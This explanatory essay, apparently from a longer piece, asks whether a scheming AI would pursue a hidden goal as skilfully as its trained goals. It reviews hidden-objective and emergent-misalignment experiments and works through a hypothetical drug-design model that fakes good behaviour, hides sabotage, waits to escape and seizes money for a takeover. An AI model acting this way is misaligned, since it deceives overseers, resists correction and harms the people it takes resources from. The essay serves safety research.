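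Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. The replication shows that the result holds for another network, but it isn't an independent check, because Marks was one of the researchers and they used the same documents. They trained the model to exploit 46 biases and held out five, removing every training example that a classifier marked as exploiting a held-out bias or offering an opportunity to exploit one.

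They then tested five of the trained biases and all five held-out ones, with 100 questions for each bias. Each question gave the model an obvious opportunity to exploit the bias where doing so was clearly inappropriate. For example, one was a request for a classic French onion soup recipe, which shouldn't contain chocolate. They used another language model to judge whether each answer exploited the bias. Training made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often, so it did act on parts of the objective that training had never reinforced.

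This result depended on the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same question. Compared with the model's starting point, training increases

log π(better answer | question) − log π(worse answer | question)

Here the "better" answer was the one that exploited more of the trained biases. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate the better answers, it exploited those biases more but exploited the held-out ones less than it had after reading the documents alone.

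They suggest that the filter caused this. Suppose adding chocolate to recipes is a held-out bias, and the filter misses a soup recipe. Neither answer contains chocolate, but the better one exploits another bias by giving the population of France in brackets. Imitation trains the model on the whole of the better answer, including its lack of chocolate. DPO reinforces only what distinguishes the two answers, so the model learns to exploit biases without learning to leave out chocolate. If this explanation is right, the imitating model did worse on held-out biases because it had learned from its data not to exploit them. An experimenter who saw only that model might wrongly conclude that language models don't act on parts of a hidden objective that were never reinforced.

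### One objective or fifty habits

If the model was pursuing high scores, the held-out biases were new ways to achieve a goal that training had already reinforced through the other 46 biases. In that case, they were more like the longer routes in Sokoban than like a new final goal. But the model might instead have learned a simpler habit of doing whatever the documents described.

A further test helps distinguish these explanations. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. They attributed the preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician, then asked the model about an unrelated article. A model pursuing high scores should act on the preference more often when it is attributed to a reward model. The gap between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training in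 the original Haiku model. It grew only slightly in the Llama model, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The Llama model may therefore exploit held-out biases without having a general goal of pleasing reward models.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a single pattern of activity inside the Llama model that appeared when the model quoted populations, added unnecessary decimal places or recommended films, and when it processed the original documents. This suggests that the behaviours share a mechanism. It is weak evidence for a single objective, though, because the pattern also appears in response to chemistry and other technical text, and a pattern that accompanies a behaviour may not cause it.

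*Introspection Adapters* (2026) tested the replicated model with an added component that gets models to report behaviours they have learned. The model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, including one it had generalised to without direct training, but it never reported that it was trying to maximise its score. The researchers had trained the component on models with only one behaviour each, so the component may be bad at finding an objective that unites dozens of them.

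These results provide little evidence about competence, because the exploitation rate measures how often the model recalls a bias and acts on it, and almost any capable model could carry out the act. Llama could have added chocolate to an onion soup recipe before any of this training if a user had asked for it.

### Acting on a description

To add chocolate to the soup, the model must connect a question about cooking with a document about reward models that isn't in the conversation. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) tested it by training models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One description stated that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The researchers then asked the model how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary question written in English. They included no examples of any of the seven tasks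 in training, and checked by hand that the descriptions contained none.

The largest model they tested was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Its results depended on how the training data presented the descriptions:

| Training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No descriptions | 2% |
| Many copies of the same descriptions | At most 6% |
| 300 different paraphrases of each description | 17% |

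The researchers attribute the difference between 2% and 6% to noise. Adding demonstrations of other chatbots' tasks without paraphrasing the descriptions didn't help. A model may need to be trained on a fact in many forms before it can act on it.

The 17% is an average over seven very different tasks, including giving a country's telephone code and answering incorrectly on purpose. A model that always did one task and never did the other six would average 14%, so the 17% could come from a high success rate on one task and almost no success on the rest.

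Larger models did better in both families tested, GPT-3 and LLaMA-1. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions, but they were worse than larger models at acting on them. Some of this gap was ordinary lack of skill, because smaller models also did worse when the prompt contained the description.

Combining facts was harder still. In another test, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to connect a document about the company with another about the task. The best model was right 9% of the time. With one version of the prompt, GPT-3 answered most questions in German, so it had the ability, but very unevenly.

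These models are old, and the test didn't let them reason in writing before answering. The tasks were also familiar from pretraining. GPT-3 could already write German, so the experiment tested whether a description could get a model to use a skill it already had, not whether the model could develop a new one to satisfy the description.

### When reward takes over from the description

Berglund and colleagues also tested what happens when a described behaviour later earns a reward. They trained LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin, using the reward

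R = positive sentiment (0 to 1) + 10 if the answer is in German

The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. After 500 training steps, models that had read about Pangolin were answering in German 88% of the time, with an average reward of 9.16. Models that hadn't read about it never discovered the bonus, and their reward levelled off at 0.94.

The description made German answers common enough for reward to reinforce them. After this training, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the behaviour no longer depended on which chatbot the description was about.

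Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) found in *Out-of-Context Abduction* that descriptions can also prepare GPT-4o for later training. After training on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, the model showed more of a chatbot's behaviour when they trained it in stages to do so. It could also name at least one of the chatbots from sample replies, although its training had included no dialogue with them.

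*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and used far more text. It gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. For half of the models, training began with 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared, and this was enough to induce it. However, the later training that taught the models not to confess also included demonstrations of the behaviour, so the finished models do not test what descriptions can do alone. The study measured the share of scenarios in which each behaviour appeared, not how skilfully the model carried it out.

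A model can also learn from documents without changing its behaviour as intended. Models that learn to reward hack, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated, can become misaligned in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this wider misalignment with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The attempt failed. Documents about a goal in a model's training data evidently don't reliably predict what it will do after further training.

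### Insecure code and ruling the world

Models can also acquire dispositions that nobody described or demonstrated in the added training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

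The effect depended on what the training examples implied about the model's intentions. It appeared neither in models trained on secure code nor in models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Like out-of-context reasoning, the effect was stronger in more capable models, with a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker recent models.

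Other researchers have produced the same effect with other training data. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

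The narrow training probably doesn't create these dispositions from nothing. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varied across test questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Betley and colleagues also produced this misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained. Pretraining text contains many villains, and the narrow training may make the model more likely to write like one. If so, the skill behind a misaligned answer could come from pretraining, even though the model never practised anything like it during the narrow training.

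The answers that Betley and colleagues kept can't show how competently such a model would pursue a misaligned goal. The team had GPT-4o rate each answer for harm and coherence, and discarded the incoherent ones. This filter was reasonable for their purpose, because nonsense isn't evidence of bad intentions, but it also removed some of the clearest failures of competence. That could matter a lot for some kinds of training data. Betley and colleagues note that when other researchers trained models on incorrect answers written by humans, misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherence.

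The 20% rate of misaligned answers is not directly comparable to the trained model's rate of writing insecure code, which was above 80%. An answer about ruling the world counts as misaligned if it expresses a harmful aim, while code counts as insecure only if it contains a security flaw. Betley and colleagues describe the misaligned behaviour as "non-goal-directed", and they caution that their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice.

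*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) comes closer to studying goals by asking misaligned models about their intentions. Models trained on trivia averaged 0.92 on a measure of how often they chose harmful options, compared with 0.19 for models trained on code. Some also wrote about seeking power when asked about their goals. But choosing an option on a questionnaire requires no planning, and a model can write about power without being able to make a workable plan to get it.

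### The missing comparison

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that AI agents acted capably outside their assigned task in July 2026. They apparently did so to understand how they were scored, so the incident isn't a clear case of agents pursuing a final goal that was never rewarded.

None of the experiments described here compares a model's competence on a trained goal with its competence on an equally difficult hidden goal. Most measure how often a behaviour appears. Berglund and colleagues measured correct performance and also tested the model on tasks it had seen demonstrated, but these were different tasks, so a difference between the two scores could come from the tasks themselves.

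Swapping the goals between two copies of the same model would remove this problem. Suppose each copy runs a simulated shop for a year. Researchers reward model A for making a profit, and it only reads documents describing it as a system that aims to reduce waste. They reward model B for reducing waste, and it only reads documents describing it as a system that aims for profit. Suppose also that the researchers can confirm which goal each model is pursuing in each test. Here are some invented scores out of 1:

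| | Pursuing profit | Pursuing less waste |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, trained on profit | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Model B, trained on waste | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Comparing the two models on the same goal shows a loss of 0.20 from the lack of training each time. Looking at only one model would suggest a loss of 0.30 for model A or 0.10 for model B, but both figures are distorted because reducing waste is the harder goal in this example.

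The researchers would still need to find out why model B did worse on the untrained goal. They could tell it in the prompt to make a profit. If its score rose from 0.60 to 0.75, most of the loss would have come from failing to recall the goal or to pursue it fully, and at most 0.05 from a lack of skill. The task would have to be hard enough for skill to matter, so adding chocolate to recipes would not work.

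Researchers would also need to check that installing the hidden goal hadn't damaged the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that researchers too often train a model organism only to show the target behaviour, and should also test whether it has kept its general knowledge and still writes naturally. Without such tests, researchers could mistake a general loss of ability for a weakness specific to the hidden goal. When Wang, Bau and Wallace trained models to have demographic biases in clinical reasoning, DPO kept the models closer to the original than supervised fine-tuning did.

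## Would a schemer pursue its hidden goal as competently as its trained goals?

None of the experiments described so far swaps a trained goal and a hidden one between two models, so any answer about schemers has to rest on argument and on analogies with people and simpler systems. Carlsmith quotes an example from Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, in which developers train a model to design drugs and the model comes to value scientific discovery for its own sake. It hopes to run enormous particle-collider experiments one day. It expects its developers to train away this curiosity if they notice it, so in the meantime it designs drugs as helpfully as it can.

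This model would be as good at some parts of its plan to get a collider as it is at designing drugs, but not at others.

### From good behaviour to open pursuit

| Stage | What the model does | What training rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Performing well in training | Designs good drugs so that it keeps its goal and gains power later | This very behaviour |
| Working covertly | Looks for a chance to escape, and perhaps sabotages safety research | Many of the skills involved, usually for other purposes |
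| Acting openly | Gathers money and equipment, then builds and runs the collider | Some of the early steps in other settings, none of the last ones |

In the first stage, the two kinds of competence hardly differ. The best thing the model can do for its collider is to design good drugs, which is what training rewards. The only extra skill it needs is working out that designing good drugs helps the collider.

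The covert stage is more mixed. If the model deliberately does bad work on safety research, it loses reward whenever its developers can tell. But if it hides a security flaw in a program that passes every test, it earns as much as it would for an honest program, so training may accidentally reinforce the sabotage. Some covert behaviour would then count as rewarded under the strict definition of an unrewarded goal. A cautious schemer could also avoid sabotage and, as Carlsmith points out, act just like a model that only cares about reward until it sees an obvious opportunity. The covert stage would then consist of waiting and checking for one.

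Acting openly makes the model's work easier because it no longer has to invent explanations for its supervisors or guard against audits. But its work is then also least like anything it practised. Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the period over which training actively pushes a model to get good results. A schemer's goal concerns what happens after the episode, so training never directly optimises the model for achieving it.

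### A general ability to pursue goals

The argument for equal competence starts from the claim that varied training produces a general ability to pursue goals. People seem to have something like this ability. Carlsmith observes that if you describe almost any task to a person, they will work out how to do it and often do a decent job on the first try. He expects AI systems that match people across many tasks to have something like it too.

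In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains why training might produce such an engine. He argues that many different tasks teach a model the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because those lessons share a simple logical structure. He compares this with arithmetic, which works the same way whatever you are counting. The drug-design model learns to break a project into parts, notice when an experiment has failed and decide which measurement to take next. It would need all of these skills to build a collider.

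Carlsmith also gives the best reason for doubt. A mind with limited time often does better at a narrow range of tasks if it relies on rules of thumb. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will usually beat one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts would fail if the trader switched to cryptocurrency. Similarly, a model that has examined millions of molecules may have learned to sense which ones look promising, but that sense doesn't help it choose a magnet.

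How serious this objection seems may depend on one's view of intelligence. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue that some AI researchers treat intelligence as a single universal capacity and others as a collection of capacities that depend on context. They find that researchers rarely state which view they hold, although it affects how they interpret evidence. Someone with the first view will take an AI's success at drug design as evidence of a general capacity that it could also use to build colliders, while someone with the second will take it mainly as evidence about drug design.

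A bond trader who moves to cryptocurrency can still reason about the new market, though more slowly and with more mistakes at first. This suggests that rules of thumb add to general ability without replacing it. Developers also have reason to favour general ability, because they want to sell models that can handle tasks nobody anticipated. It is therefore reasonable to expect a capable schemer to have general ability, and so to have some useful skill at pursuing its hidden goal. It would be as skilled at that goal as at its trained goals only if its rules of thumb transferred as well.

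### Goals, habits and the goal slot

A general engine helps the schemer only if the engine will work for the hidden goal. It would do so easily under what Carlsmith calls clean goal-directedness, in which the goal slot is separate from the engine and its world model. If the content of the slot changes from "design drugs" to "build colliders", the whole engine works on building colliders, and nothing else has to change. Soares similarly describes what a capable system optimises for as a free parameter.

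On the messy picture, the model's behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger. A habit of double-checking toxicity data might be a skill, a value or both, and nobody could remove the value and leave the skill intact. Carlsmith treats the two pictures as ends of a spectrum and suspects people are somewhere in the middle, though he admits he isn't fully clear about the distinction.

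Even a clean engine can only pursue goals that the model can represent, as the lamp on the ring showed. A schemer built on a language model would rarely be limited in this way, because people have written about most things it might want. The theorem that generally competent agents contain a world model also gives the clean picture some support, although the theorem doesn't show that an agent can use that world model for a new purpose.

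In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than giving the agent a goal. If we reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, it may learn something like "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". This rule combines a skill, a goal and a trigger. If most of an agent's competence takes this form, the agent can't simply use its grabbing skill for a new goal, because the skill is triggered by seeing rubbish.

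Turner and Quintin Pope have extended the idea to people. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, a research centre where Turner worked, they think human values form through reward and influence decisions in the contexts that activate them. For example, when a friend smiles at your joke, your brain strengthens the thoughts that led you to tell it.

However, Turner's account doesn't rule out a general planning engine. He notes that a wide range of tasks could jointly reinforce one way of thinking, while each task reinforces its own special habits only in a narrow context. He is discussing thoughts about reward, but the same would be true of planning. Solving mazes and writing sonnets have few habits in common, so a procedure that helps with both gets reinforced more widely than one that helps with only one of them. The essay is also about methods that adjust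 a policy directly according to reward, and Turner says he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model.

His account implies, surprisingly, that a schemer can get a great deal of practice reasoning from its hidden goal without ever achieving it. Suppose the drug-design model works hard because it has reasoned that good drugs will eventually lead to a collider. That reasoning contributed to the reward, so training should strengthen it.

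The practice is very narrow, though, because the reasoning always concludes that the model should do well in training. Carlsmith suggests that a model might store this conclusion instead of deriving it each time. Training could then reinforce the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it, leaving a model that still designs good drugs but is no longer a schemer.

Researchers moved the maze network's goal by editing its activations. The network showed signs of entanglement, but it is tiny compared with any model that could scheme.

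### The animal lover on the factory farm

Carlsmith illustrates entanglement with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a compassionate animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but loves doing farm work efficiently. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him push the animals into their cages less forcefully.

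Bob is in the same position as a schemer in the first stage, doing well at a job that he values only as a means. The example suggests that a schemer might be worse at its trained tasks than a model that cares about them directly. We can't immediately infer from it how good the schemer would be at its hidden goal; if anything, Bob's compassion would help him if he later opened an animal sanctuary.

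But training changes a schemer's habits as well as testing them. Carlsmith imagines a machine that adjusts the animal lover's brain for decades, making each efficient action on the farm more likely next time. Afterwards, the animal lover may still want to donate to charity but be much less sensitive to the animals nearby. They would have Fred's habits and Bob's goal, and would make a worse sanctuary owner than someone who had spent those decades caring for animals. A schemer could have the same trouble when it starts to act openly. Carlsmith mentions that it might keep following habits from training for a while after a takeover because it can't yet break them.

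There are many human counterexamples. Carlsmith notes that spies work effectively for governments they despise and that some people work at hedge funds only to give the money away, and he treats the farm example as an extreme case. AI systems may also differ from people. A person's disgust is hard to switch off, but we don't know whether a model's hidden goal would interfere with its work at all.

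### Familiar steps, strange steps

The last argument for equal competence is that plans for different goals share many steps. Almost any ambitious goal requires money, computing power, other people's cooperation and a way to avoid being shut down, which safety researchers call instrumental convergence. A model trained to run research projects is rewarded for managing budgets, persuading suppliers and repairing software, so it may have practised most of a plan to build a collider without ever trying to build one. The agents in earlier experiments often did well on new combinations of familiar parts.

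But a familiar step can become unfamiliar in a new setting. A model that raises money for its employer has the company's name, bank account and lawyers behind it, and it has none of these when it raises money for itself in secret. At the end of the plan come steps that it has never practised in any form. A few such steps can do a lot of damage. Suppose the plan has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model succeeds at each with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the plan is

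0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If its chance of success falls to 80% on just two of the steps, this becomes

0.98¹⁸ × 0.80² ≈ 0.44

Nine tenths of the plan is as familiar to the model as before, but the model succeeds only two thirds as often. The two weak steps would reduce its success rate by the same proportion whether the plan had five other steps or fifty.

This calculation allows only one attempt at each step. Suppose the model can tell when a step has failed and try it once more, with the same chance of success. A familiar step then fails only 0.04% of the time and an unfamiliar one 4%. The chance of completing the plan is 99% if all the steps are familiar and 91% if two are not, so retrying closes most of the gap. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the result depends on whether the model can detect and retry failed steps.

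A schemer is least likely to get a second attempt while it works covertly, because its first mistake may reveal it to its supervisors. When it acts openly, it can try again after a failure, for example by rebuilding a magnet that doesn't work, provided that nobody can stop it. Open steps are further from its training than covert ones, so the steps furthest from its training may allow the most room for error.

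### Goals that nothing corrects

The model can only try again if it notices that something has gone wrong. In training, it can learn from the reward whether it has designed a good drug, but it gets no feedback on its progress towards its hidden goal of building a collider.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that training corrects a model's false beliefs, because they produce wrong predictions, but that nothing similar corrects a goal that works well on the training tasks and leads to bad outcomes elsewhere. Yudkowsky concludes that developers will struggle to give a model the right goal, but his argument also implies that training corrects much of the knowledge a schemer needs. If the drug-design model has false beliefs about magnets, budgets or people, some training task is likely to expose them, but no task tests its judgement of whether a particular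 collider would satisfy its curiosity.

The hidden goal may change during training. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out that a model that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would both behave well in training, for the same strategic reason. Training could therefore turn one goal into the other without any loss of reward. If the goal drifts like this, the model can't build up skills specific to it.

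The hidden goal might also drift towards the trained task. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine reinforces every good placement. The altruist could end up loving bricks. A model that changed like this would be very competent at its new goal, because its developers had trained it on that goal.

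Byrnes offers a reason why a lack of external feedback might not hold a schemer back. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody has marked their work, because they can judge for themselves whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. A model with this ability could think through the unfamiliar parts of its plan and discard bad ideas before acting on them.

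Byrnes thinks most human progress combines this kind of judgement with experiments, and that good judgement lets people learn more from each experiment. He also thinks progress requires keeping what one has learned and building on it. When he wrote, he didn't think publicly available models could do this much, because they lost their discoveries at the end of a conversation unless developers trained on them. Developers have since found partial workarounds. For example, models did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved their reasoning from one move to the next.

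### Do capabilities or alignment generalise further?

Safety researchers have argued for years about a similar-sounding question, whether a system's capabilities (its skills) generalise further than its alignment (its pursuit of what its developers intended). Soares claims that they do. He argues that as a system becomes more able, it will learn to think well in almost any field, because good thinking has the same structure everywhere and mistakes lead to bad results. But he says nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers wanted, so in unfamiliar situations it will remain capable and stop being aligned.

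His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, and it eventually produced people who use contraception and have landed on the Moon, although it never selected for skill at rocket engineering. This may be the best real example we have of great competence at a goal that the original training process never rewarded.

But evolution was only part of rocket engineers' training. They also studied for years and learned from rockets that exploded. The example therefore suggests that a system can become competent at a new goal if it keeps learning while pursuing it. It is much weaker evidence about a system's first attempts, or about a model whose weights no longer change. Byrnes also considers evolution a poor analogy for AI training and prefers to compare training with what a person learns in one lifetime.

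Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Millidge argues that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. The part of a language model's training set-up that judges answers is often a small addition to a much larger network. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also be cautious and assume it is bad, while a system that is unsure how to achieve something has to explore. So if a model learns human values at all, it should be able to apply them to situations it couldn't produce itself.

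Byrnes gives the example of a super-plague, which he doesn't know how to make but firmly opposes making. He thinks the two sides differ partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. Those who expect people to check an AI system's work at every step can hope to correct its values whenever it discovers new options, while those who expect it to make discoveries by itself for years worry that these will undermine its values.

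*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* agrees with Soares, but for a different reason. Training tends to favour simple solutions. The essay argues that this helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations much more than it helps "acting aligned". On this view, models that stop acting aligned generally won't be confused about what their supervisors want.

None of these arguments compares a model's skill at a trained goal with its skill at a hidden one. Soares's argument comes closest to supporting equal competence, since he expects the same engine to work whatever the goal. But his argument requires only that a system be dangerously good at what it pursues. A schemer could meet that condition and still be better at a trained task, such as designing drugs, than at pursuing its hidden goal.

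Millidge's argument doesn't show that a schemer would be incompetent either, because it applies to hidden values as much as to human ones. The drug-design model should easily recognize that a working collider would serve its goal and a broken one would not, but it should find building a working one much harder. It would have the same difficulty if its developers openly asked for a collider. Millidge therefore gives us a reason to expect weak performance on unfamiliar steps, but not to expect worse performance because the goal is hidden.

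Soares and Millidge could both be largely right about a schemer. It could recognise exactly what it wanted and reason well about how to get it, but still fail at steps that require practice.

### Which weaknesses training can see

A schemer's weakness can make it less dangerous, less likely to arise, or both, depending on whether the weakness lowers its reward during training.

| What the model does badly | Does this cost reward in training? | Main effect |
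|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from its hidden goal to good behaviour | Yes | Schemers are less likely to arise |
| Doing a job that it values only as a means | Yes | Schemers are less likely to arise |
| Sabotaging work without being caught | Only if it tries | Schemers do less harm, or wait |
| Judging when to escape | Only if it tries too early or spends too much effort checking | Schemers are easier to catch |
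| Building the collider | No | The hidden goal fails |

If the drug-design model couldn't build a collider, it would earn exactly as much reward as a model that could. Training therefore doesn't select against schemers that are bad at the final steps of their plans, and it improves their skill at those steps only by accident.

By contrast, a model that sometimes failed to see how working on the collider would get it drugs would work less hard at those times, and training would change it. Carlsmith discusses several kinds of extra reasoning that a schemer must do and a model with the intended goal can skip. The schemer has to work out that it should do well in training and keep checking whether it can escape. If it also wants to sabotage its developers' work, it has to plan the sabotage and cover its tracks.

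He makes a rough estimate of the cost of the first kind. Suppose the network has 1,000 layers and performs up to 10,000 calculations in sequence for each input. If it needs ten of them to decide to do well, and starts on the task only afterwards, the decision uses

10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

of the sequence. A schemer might make up for this by having a simpler goal, since so many different goals would lead it to behave well. But Carlsmith estimates that even a complicated concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001% of its parameters. The saving looks a thousand times smaller than the cost.

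The two percentages measure different things, computation and storage, so we can't simply subtract one from the other. Carlsmith calls the estimate hazy. Scheming would add less overhead for a model that could store its decision, or reason about scheming and drugs at the same time. He also doubts that training is always precise enough for either difference to affect the result. Accidents, such as when developers happen to stop training, could easily matter more.

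He expects the other kinds of reasoning to be more demanding. He compares a schemer looking for a chance to escape to someone planning a crime in a police state, where the police set traps and control much of what the person can find out. If the schemer waits too long, its own work may help people make AI systems safer. If it puts too much effort into checking, its work suffers and training penalises it. Sabotage is harder still. A spy in the Manhattan Project who only pretended to be loyal could behave like any other employee, but a spy who damaged the bomb had to avoid getting caught. Developers can make some of this reasoning harder by giving models less time, making them plan in writing that people can read, or setting better traps.

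Carlsmith adds a more speculative argument that resembles the case of Bob and Fred. Someone who loves stacking bricks will probably do it better over a million years than someone equally clever who does it for money. If this is also true of models, training should favour those that care about the task itself. He doesn't put much weight on the argument.

None of this shows how likely schemers are overall. The argument for them that Carlsmith takes most seriously is that a very wide variety of goals would motivate scheming. Belrose and Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. But if Carlsmith is right, the same variety counts against equal competence, because if a schemer's goal could be almost anything, there is no particular reason that training would have prepared the model to achieve it.

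### A failed collider can still do harm

A schemer's clumsiness may not protect us if it affects only the last steps of a plan. Suppose the model in the 20-step plan has seized all the money and machines it needs by the end of step 18, and the two weak steps are the last two, building and running the collider. The model then completes its plan only 44% of the time, but it still seizes the money and machines 70% of the time, as often as a model with no weak steps. The people it took them from suffer that loss whether or not the collider works.

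If the weak steps come earlier, in the escape or the takeover, the model gets through step 18 only 46% of the time. In both cases, it completes the whole plan 44% of the time. For safety, then, a schemer's competence at gaining power matters much more than its competence at achieving its final goal. Unfortunately, gaining power is also the part of the plan that relies most on the general skills developers reward.

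Carlsmith suggests that scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness than many trained tasks do, so a schemer may also be less messy than the average model. A helpful assistant can get much of its reward from good habits, but a schemer has to base its good behaviour on a calculation about power and be ready to stop behaving well when the calculation changes. Carlsmith's example is AlphaStar, a program trained to play the video game StarCraft. It adapts well enough to win games, but it would have to be far more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan for power.

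Suppose developers train 100 models, of which 20 are clean and 80 are messy. If half of the clean models and one in twenty of the messy ones become schemers, there will be 10 clean schemers and 4 messy ones. Clean models then make up about 71% of the schemers, but only 20% of all the models. These numbers are invented too, but clean models will be overrepresented among schemers whenever they are more likely than messy ones to scheme. Evidence that most models are messy is a good reason to expect fewer schemers, but a weaker reason to expect any schemers that do arise to be incompetent. However, even a clean schemer would have had no practice at building a collider.
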